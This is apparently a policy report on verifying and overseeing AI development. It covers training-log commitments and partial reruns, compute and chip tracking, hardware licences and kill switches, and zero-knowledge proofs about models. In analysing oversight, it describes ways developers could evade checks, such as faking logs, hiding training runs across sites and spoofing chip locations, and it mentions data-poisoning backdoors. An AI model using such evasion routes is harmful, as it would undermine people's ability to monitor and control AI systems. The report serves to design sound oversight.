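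A procedure also protects no one if officials can go around it. The 2018 Act's provisions on consultation and notice did not stop Lutnick's letter. If a new law left this route open, a future commerce secretary could avoid the law's tests, deadlines and review by judges. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to apply the center's proposed safeguards to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with these issues.

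## Training logs: what they prove and what they expose

A training log could settle disputes about how a developer made a model, such as how much compute the training took or whether the data included material on hacking. It could not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, which was about what the finished model could do. Regulators mostly have to take the developer's word on compute and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check. A log detailed enough to allow such a check would also be worth stealing, because it would contain nearly everything needed to rebuild the model.

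### What a log contains

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on one batch of data. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch, the code and the settings can repeat the step and see whether they get the same result. A full log therefore includes:

- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals, along with the optimiser state (running averages that help the software decide how far to move each weight next)
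- the training data, or fingerprints of it, and the order in which the model saw it
- random seeds, the starting numbers from which the software generates its "random" choices, such as the initial weights
- the code and settings
- the types of chip, the software versions, and the start and end times.

Storing a thousand checkpoints of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 2.8 petabytes, even without the optimiser state.

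### Committing to a log without revealing it

A developer can publish a hash of each file in its log, the same kind of fingerprint that certificate logs use. This hash, which cryptographers call a commitment, commits the developer to the file's contents without revealing them. If the developer later shows the file to a verifier, the verifier hashes it and checks that the result matches the published hash, so the developer cannot substitute another file.

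A hash reveals almost nothing about a checkpoint, since nobody could guess billions of weights, but it can reveal more about a file that people can guess. If a developer published a separate hash for every document in its data, a novelist could hash their own book and look for a match. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed record of the data, code and settings behind a model, with random seeds included as hashes. But a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit seed. A developer can prevent such guessing by adding a long secret random number to each file or seed before hashing it.

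A commitment also does not show that the log is true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger made of linked hashes and acknowledges that checking it shows whether the record is intact, but not whether the training took place as recorded. A developer could write a false log and commit to it. To find out whether a log is true, someone has to repeat some of the training.

### Rerunning part of the training

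*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea partly to settle ownership disputes. Only the company that trained a model should have the intermediate checkpoints, so it could use them to prove that a rival had stolen the model. Regulators have a harder problem, because the suspect is the company that did the training. It knows the true log, and it may be willing to spend more on a false one than the training cost. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the method to this case, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested a version of it on small language models.

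Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all the developers combined. The verifier therefore checks a sample:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, code and settings. In the version by Choi and colleagues, it calculates the random seed from hashes of the data, so changing a single bit of the data would produce a completely different data order and starting point.
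2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to each one. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
4. For each of these, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the final checkpoint, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
5. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint, reruns the segment, and compares the resulting weights with the ones that the developer recorded.

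The developer has to commit before anyone picks the segments. Otherwise it could record those segments honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking researchers' training runs, picks them using a random value that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

The verifier measures the distance between the rerun's final weights and the recorded checkpoint, then divides it by the distance the weights moved during the segment. For example, if the weights moved 50 units and the rerun ends 0.5 units from the checkpoint, the error is 1%. The verifier accepts the weights as matching if the error is below a set tolerance.

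Researchers found ways to deceive some of the early schemes, and Choi and colleagues designed their tests to catch the methods published by then.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a developer has misreported a fraction f of the segments and the verifier reruns s of them. The chance that any one of them is honest is 1 − f, so the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − f)^s. The chance of catching at least one misreported segment is therefore:

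1 − (1 − f)^s

If the developer misreported 1% of the segments and the verifier checks 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance falls quickly when the false part of the log is smaller:

| Share of segments misreported | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The run's length in segments, which is not in the formula, has a large effect on the cost of verification. If a run that cost $140 million has 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them means redoing 0.3% of the work, which would cost the verifier about $420,000. If the same run had only 1,000 segments, the verifier would have to repeat 30% of it, at a cost of $42 million.

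Shorter segments take less computation to check but require more checkpoints. For a model the size of Kimi K3, 100,000 checkpoints would take up 280 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage by picking which segments to check after each full pass through the data and letting the developer delete the other checkpoints. Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only about once, so saving much space would require picking segments more often. Deleting checkpoints reduces what a thief could take, but it also leaves less evidence for an investigator with a new question later.

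The formula assumes that rerunning a misreported segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks catch the developer about 78% of the time instead of 95%. Very small changes can also matter, because a few data points can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). If only one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

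Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less compute and that the verifier can apply to every segment. A model does unusually well on data it has just trained on, so the verifier can test each checkpoint on a sample of the data the developer says came just before it. With 1% of the data, their new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training. The verifier can use them to detect that a developer trained on less data than it declared, but cannot use them to find undeclared data, because it does not know what to test for.

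### Why an honest rerun may not match

Two computers can follow the same training instructions and end up with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. If it adds another 0.4, it gets 100 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers at the same time, and different chips group them differently. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences build up.

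This is why the verifier needs a tolerance, and whoever sets it has some power over the developer. A dishonest developer can make small changes unnoticed if the tolerance is too loose, but an honest one can fail verification if it is too tight. An official who wanted to delay a model could therefore insist on a tight tolerance and justify it as caution.

Exact reruns would remove this discretion, since any difference would mean that something was wrong. Engineers have made progress towards them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic, which means that the same machine with the same setup always gives the same result. A verifier might still need the same type of chip. In one case that the paper cites, fixing the order of additions to make results repeatable also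 slowed matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, by about 20%.

The company Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues report that anyone can replay any step of its training on ordinary hardware, including Apple computers, and get the same bits. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine and calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps. On the 48 chips they used, training ran about five times slower than with conventional software. Gensyn's library for these calculations is proprietary, so auditors depend on one company's code for the comparison.

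*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a model's linear layers, where it does most of its matrix multiplication, gave identical results on three generations of chips. This result is for running a finished model, which is simpler than training one.

### What the method cannot yet do

Checking how a small model was trained now takes much less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes a signed, append-only record during training and replays about 1% of the updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and in their main tests it slowed training by at most 19%. The system can show whether a developer used a particular piece of data. But the practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma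 assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption seems reasonable for the academic leaderboard they built, but less so for a company with billions of dollars at stake. Kimi K3 is also more than a thousand times larger than any model they tested.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive, causes a more basic problem. The model produces much of the data during training, so the developer cannot commit to it in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking how the developer generates such data, but this still needs research. The gap is large because frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

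Nobody has proved that partial reruns would catch every kind of false log. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have run only limited experiments and that someone may find new ways to cheat. Even a perfect check would cover only the training that a developer declares. To rule out a secret second run, a verifier would have to account for the working hours of the developer's chips. A true log also doesn't show that a model is safe, but an auditor can use it to decide where to look for problems.

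### Who keeps the log

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see the developer's data and weights and will keep them secure. After the breach of the FBI's wiretap network, that is a lot to assume. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise both information and power. How serious this is depends mainly on where the log is:

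| Arrangement | What a thief could take from the overseer | What could leak | What another agency could demand | Leverage over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the log and publishes hashes | Only the hashes | Files that people can guess | The log, from the developer | Little |
| Auditor reads it on site | Notes and reports | What the auditor remembers | Notes and testimony | A bad report, or none |
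| Regulator stores copies | Every model in the archive | Any file, through staff | Copies, perhaps without the developer knowing | Threats to disclose secrets or use them in another case |
| Neutral centre reruns samples | Files present during a check | Little more than the result | Files that the centre has not yet erased | Delay, if there is only one centre |

A developer that keeps its own log takes on little new risk, because it already has the weights and the data. But if it must keep old files that it might otherwise have deleted, thieves could steal them and courts could demand them. Some training data, such as medical records, is also sensitive. Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods and keeping such data in its owner's country. If a developer refused to open a segment, Shavit would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, although an honest company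 might have lost the file.

An auditor who works at the developer's offices does not need to take any weights away, but the developer controls the computers that report whether a rerun matched. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this problem, in which the developer reruns a chosen segment itself and saves checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks a shorter segment between these checkpoints, and the process repeats until the segment is short enough for the verifier to rerun on its own hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often make up for technology that is not ready.

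A regulator's archive would be the most dangerous arrangement, because a single break-in could expose the weights of every frontier model on file. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data and receive encrypted checkpoints from developers. Encryption protects files in storage, but someone has to decrypt a checkpoint before rerunning training from it. Other agencies may also want the files. For instance, a log that a developer filed with CAISI for safety testing could become evidence for an export order. An official could even threaten to tell copyright holders what is in a developer's training data.

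A regulator has some good reasons to want copies. A developer can go bankrupt or destroy evidence, and investigators could recheck old records when better tests become available. But the regulator could get much of this benefit by storing only the hashes and requiring the developer to keep the files for a fixed period, with penalties for losing them.

Shavit proposes a neutral computing centre, or "trusted cluster", with chips that both sides trust and no connection to the outside world. The developer brings in the files, the centre confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the chosen segments, and the verifier learns only whether the log passed. The centre still holds valuable secrets for a short time, since a checkpoint from late in training is almost the finished model. Its host country could also demand data from it, just as SWIFT's data centre in Virginia made it harder for the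 network to resist American subpoenas. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that rival states both trust "a tall order", but it should be easier to arrange between a government and companies in its own country.

The safest arrangement seems to be for the developer to keep the log, the regulator to hold the hashes, and several neutral centres to rerun samples. A single centre with a long queue could hold up every developer, as the accredited laboratory did in the Larkfield example. Commitments make it easier to have several centres, because any centre with suitable chips can check the same hashes, so a developer facing a long wait at one can go to another. With exact reruns, the centres would not need identical chips or an agreed tolerance, and if two of them got different results from the same segment, a third could find out which was wrong.

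## Tracking and locking computing power

A training log covers only the training that a developer declares, so anyone looking for secret training has to watch the chips. Some proposals would merely tell an authority that a large training run is under way, while others would let it switch off chips in another country:

| Proposal | What the authority learns | What it can stop | Status in December 2026 |
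|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training large models | Nothing | US rule ended in January 2025 |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who rents compute | A rental | US rule covers some overseas data centres |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | A sale, if the law requires registration | Proposal |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Later sales to the same owner | Nvidia tool in use, US bill pending |
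| Hardware licences | How much a chip has computed | The chip itself | Research stage |

### Reports and customer checks

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report large training runs to the US government. Ansari explains that it also required reports from cloud companies with very large clusters. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and its network carried more than 100 gigabits a second. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the computing threshold equals 100,000 chips, about the size of a typical frontier cluster today.

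Developers had to notify the government but did not need its approval to continue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order had shown such reporting to be administratively workable, although nobody tested whether companies with something to hide would report accurately.

Cloud companies already hold much of this information. To bill their customers, they record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours. Software can also estimate what the chips are doing from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work. A company that owns its data centre also has no cloud provider to report on it.

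Customer checks resemble the ones banks make before opening an account. The cloud company finds out who owns and runs the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

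This is about as unintrusive as oversight can be, but a customer could evade it by splitting its work among several cloud companies. To prevent that, the companies would have to pool their records, and whoever kept the pooled records would see nearly all rented large-scale computing.

A new American rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and took effect on 19 November. An overseas data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from those countries now needs a licence for its chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*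 (2026).

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply. American export rules usually score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the new limit uses that score, about 750 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers would reach it. The rule would then affect data centres far smaller than those covered by the 2023 order.

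The bureau has a good reason for the rule, since a ban on selling chips to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chips abroad. But the rule also gives officials a lot of discretion. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. The secretary must consult the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser but does not need their agreement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Although several offices were involved, they all answer to the president.

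Private companies can gain similar power. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires "neoclouds", which buy AI chips and rent them out, to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia can see who the neoclouds' customers are and decide which neoclouds grow, and a neocloud that gets no chips has no official to appeal to.

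### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would list every advanced AI chip by serial number, with its owner and address. Sellers would report each sale, and inspectors could compare the list with the machines in a data centre. If a thousand chips had left the factory but were not in any declared building, the authority would know to look for them.

A registry would give officials little power to stop anyone unless the law made registration a condition of buying or using a chip. It would still hold sensitive information, because a map of every large data centre could help a saboteur or an enemy's military planners.

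A registry also goes out of date when someone smuggles a chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Location checks could keep the addresses current. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Timings from several servers narrow down the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip reply faster than the signal travels.

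Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres has it. The method also can't show who is using the chip remotely. Well-resourced owners might fake a chip's location, for example by copying its secret signing key to a machine in a permitted place.

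The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, company statements, and timed signals, which it calls the toughest option.

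On 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chinese government had protested against the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

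In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

Nvidia has since shown that it can do at least some of this. On 30 November, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for the export bureau's audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates location from signal delays and from data the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to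 Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The software also uses attestation, in which hardware signs a statement identifying the software it is running. Voltgrid News reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support this. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, what happens to companies that refuse, or whether the bureau will receive location data outside audits.

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 and announced within about a year that some customers would have to use it, although Congress had not yet passed the tracking bill. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems, says the company will adopt the tool if doing so helps its customers get approval for chips. He also says that customers in Malaysia who have passed background checks now face another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence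 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### Accounting for chip-hours

An authority can know where chips are without knowing what they are being used for. Chip-hour accounting compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator can show it did. If the difference is too small for a large training run, the operator cannot have hidden one there.

Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each of which can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity on average. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the data centre can deliver:

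10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 32% of that. If the operator can account for more than 68% of the chip-hours, too few are left for such a run. The operator can therefore keep a good deal of its work private, which matters if some of it is for a customer or government that wants its activities kept secret.

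How much it can keep private depends on the size of the data centre, how long the hidden run could last, and how efficiently a cheat could use the chips:

| Chips | Period | Share of capacity in use | Chip-hours that a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP needs | Chip-hours to account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 days | 40% | 32% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 90 days | 60% | 21% | 79% |
| 10,000 | One year | 40% | 8% | 92% |
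| 100,000 | 90 days | 40% | 3% | 97% |

A verifier who assumes 40% use could therefore miss a developer with more efficient software. A developer could also spread the run across several sites. If it accounted for 90% of the chip-hours at each of four data centres like the one in the example, the unexplained hours would together be enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Somebody has to add up the missing hours across all of a developer's sites, and ideally across every cloud company it uses, so even a method that needs little information from each site tends to gather information in one place.

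The verifier also needs evidence that the declared work really took place. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts to propose six largely independent approaches to checking how states use thousands of AI chips over several months:

1. Security features inside the chips could record traces of their work.
2. Devices on the network cables could copy the data passing between chips, so that an analyst could compare it with the declared work.
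3. Sensors outside the chips could measure physical quantities such as power use. A trusted cluster could then rerun parts of the declared training and check that the total adds up.
4. Staff could report violations through whistleblower programmes.
5. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies could collect information on their own.

Baker and colleagues think that each approach could eventually verify compliance by itself. If they are right, no single supplier of chips or inspection equipment would have to be trustworthy, and an operator could answer a false accusation with evidence from another source. Governments could soon start interviewing staff or protecting whistleblowers, because neither requires new technology. But these approaches may fail if only a few loyal employees know about a violation. Developers could probably get around the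 technical approaches until researchers make much more progress.

A data centre running a climate simulation can use as much power as one training a model, so relying on power meters alone could lead to false alarms. Ansari found no published study of how often this would happen. An authority should know that error rate before it uses power readings to accuse anyone.

### Chips that need permission to run

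With hardware licences, an authority could stop a chip from working without sending anyone to the data centre. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that builds up to 10,000 small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Each circuit has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks part of the chip's essential logic until the owner supplies a new licence. The licensing authority signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. The chip also generates random numbers, which can prevent an owner from reusing a licence. At the speed in the data-centre example, a licence for 30 days of work would cover about 10^21 operations per chip.

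The factory would write the public key permanently into the chip. This protects the key from tampering, but it also prevents the owner from ever choosing a different licensing authority. If a thief stole the authority's secret key, nobody could replace the matching key in existing chips, a weakness that Clipper's fixed keys shared.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out. It could sign statements about the AI chip's work, and the processors in many enclosures could combine their records. For example, they could confirm, without revealing the exact amount, that a developer trained a model with less than a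 stated amount of compute.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a mechanism would erase the secret key the chip uses to sign statements. It could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, though Petrie and colleagues make this optional. It could block computations above a certain size without a current licence, or stop training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Ansari notes that one guarantee processor in a sealed box is easier to protect than thousands of circuits across a chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

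### Who may change the rules

The guarantee processor's rules are part of its firmware (built-in software), and new firmware can replace them. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups control these changes, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Such a processor normally accepts new firmware only if it has the right digital signature, so whoever can produce that signature controls the rules.

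The power to update the chips' rules matters more than the rules they start with. Suppose a legislature approves guarantee processors on the understanding that they will only report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A later update could lower the threshold to 10^24, exclude a particular company, or block the training of models with published weights. The authority would not need new hardware and might not need a new law.

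Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could be required to install an update about every three months and would otherwise block the chip, so owners could not simply ignore an update they disliked. Under their proposal, the authority could also shorten or lengthen that interval. With a three-month interval, a developer whose training run lasted four months would need at least one update to finish it.

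If the authority stopped issuing updates, every chip that needed one would stop working within three months, even without an announced ban. The owner of such a chip therefore needs the authority's permission to use it for anything, even if the only rule in force is a mild one about reporting. Someone who stole the signing key could cause the same shutdown or write new rules, and an engineer who signed a faulty update could disable many data centres by accident.

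Designers can't solve this by forbidding updates, because they will need to fix security flaws. A rival state would have little confidence in a guarantee processor with a known flaw that nobody could repair. But designers could separate security repairs from rule changes and require public notice of any new rule. They could also make a chip that misses an update fall back to a fixed set of basic rules instead of stopping.

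Petrie and colleagues include some protections of this kind. They want the whole design to be open source, so that owners and rival governments can inspect it, and they suggest that the basic rules could irrevocably allow a chip to do certain work. If the owner alone controlled the updates, outsiders could still check signed statements about the chip's work but could not stop that work. If a single government controlled them, it would have a veto over every chip with a guarantee processor, including chips in other countries. A chip could instead require licences from several parties, which would make that veto harder to use.

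### Nvidia's objection

Foreign customers have reacted badly to the mere suspicion of hidden controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" features in its H20 chip, which the United States had recently allowed Nvidia to sell to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in early August it published a longer reply in English and Chinese by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official.

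Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* was also aimed at American politicians who wanted such controls. It argues that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one flaw could shut down a whole system. Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It accepts optional software that the user controls, such as tools for monitoring a chip's performance.

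Nvidia cites Clipper as proof that built-in access creates a weakness attackers can exploit and makes users lose confidence. The comparison fits hardware licences well, because a key that could stop millions of chips would tempt spies at least as much as Clipper's databases, and the possibility of a shutdown could drive foreign customers to other suppliers. The comparison fits less well for a meter that counts operations or a check on a chip's location, since neither lets anyone read the owner's data or stop the chip.

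The post also focuses on secret controls that someone could use without the owner's knowledge. The designs by Petrie and his colleagues would be public, which answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about a single point of failure. The medical scanner example is a weaker objection to proposals that apply only to chips in large clusters, as long as nobody later extends them to other chips.

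Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to take this position. CPO Magazine reports that the Trump administration had called H20 sales a "loophole" before Huang personally lobbied it to allow them. Suspicions about a kill switch could have cost Nvidia those sales. The company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its most recent quarter. But Nvidia could also benefit from some forms of tracking. Baker and colleagues point out that if governments could verify how customers abroad used their chips, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. This may help explain why Nvidia now requires some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, after arguing in 2025 for optional software.

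### Measuring without disabling

Hardware governance researchers had already distinguished measuring what a chip does from disabling it. Petrie and colleagues, writing four months before Nvidia's post, treated verification as the basic function and enforcement as an addition. Ansari's later survey separates 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. None of this work replied directly to Nvidia, but it shows that someone can accept most of Nvidia's case against kill switches and still support meters and location checks.

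The distinction between tracking and locking is less secure when one device can do both. A guarantee processor that only measures today could start blocking work after its next update. A power meter outside the chip gives better protection because it cannot switch anything off. A government could still send the police to a data centre after a suspicious reading, but it would have to act openly, and the operator could go to court.

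To keep verification from being abused, Baker and colleagues propose several guardrails:

- Verification should cover only large-scale computing, so that small developers and ordinary users stay outside it.
- Inspectors should use technology that confirms a claim without revealing the model, data or code behind it.
- Both sides should examine the network devices and sensors thoroughly and limit what they can do.
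- Governments should be cautious about any verification device that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

These guardrails would address many of the problems in the earlier wiretap systems, but most depend on the authority respecting limits it may later want to change. The restriction to large clusters is especially vulnerable, because better algorithms will give officials a reason to include smaller ones. A limit built into the hardware would be harder to remove than one in a regulation, but also harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

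Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell afterwards that someone has interfered with it. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. That standard suits a meter, since a broken seal is useful evidence, but it isn't enough for an off-switch, which fails as soon as the owner disables it. An off-switch therefore has to be much more secure than a meter, and it does far more damage if the wrong person gains control of it.

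There is still time to decide who would control such chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Even if the companies began now, the controls would not be in place for about five and a half to eight years. Until then, governments that want to track computing power will have to rely mostly on customer checks, location software and inspections.

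## Proving facts about a model without handing it over

Registries, training logs and chip meters give an overseer information it could misuse or lose. Researchers are therefore developing ways for a verifier to learn only one agreed fact about a model, such as its score on a test. The developer can supply a mathematical proof, or both sides can let a sealed processor run the test. They can also record hashes of everything that passes through a data centre's cables and check a sample later.

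### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to her. Ben wants to convince her that the colours differ without telling her which is which. Ana puts the balls behind her back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ben then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ana can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

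To prove something about a model, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, as it would for a training log, but keeps the weights on its own computers. The verifier then sends a question, and the developer returns the model's answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

The verifier doesn't have to run the model, because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large square tables of numbers. In the ordinary way, multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n^3 multiplications. If someone claims that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

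A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3n^2 multiplications. For n = 8,000, that is 192 million instead of 512 billion. If any number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Many proof systems for language models use a more elaborate random check, called sumcheck, which doesn't require the verifier to see the tables. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer mixes random numbers into its messages so that they reveal nothing about the weights. The developer can derive the "random" choices from a hash of its own commitments instead of waiting for the verifier to make them. Anyone can then check the finished proof, even years later.

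### From small models to 400 billion weights

Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed ZkAudit, an audit scheme of this kind, in 2024. A developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The developer can then answer questions about the data or weights, such as whether the data include a copyrighted work, and prove that each answer is correct. Kang and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

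Large language models were far out of reach for most such systems at the time. Another 2024 system from Kang's group, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking agreements between states. The specialised system zkLLM did better the same year, taking 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that such models read and write. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that such proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model.

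In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. This appears to be the largest model for which anyone has published such figures.

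*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. A request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about nine seconds on average, which would cost half a cent at $2 per chip-hour. FlashProve is 72 to 94 times slower per chip than running the model normally. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and a verifier needs roughly 20 seconds to check it. The developer also spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and each commitment covers about 16 million requests.

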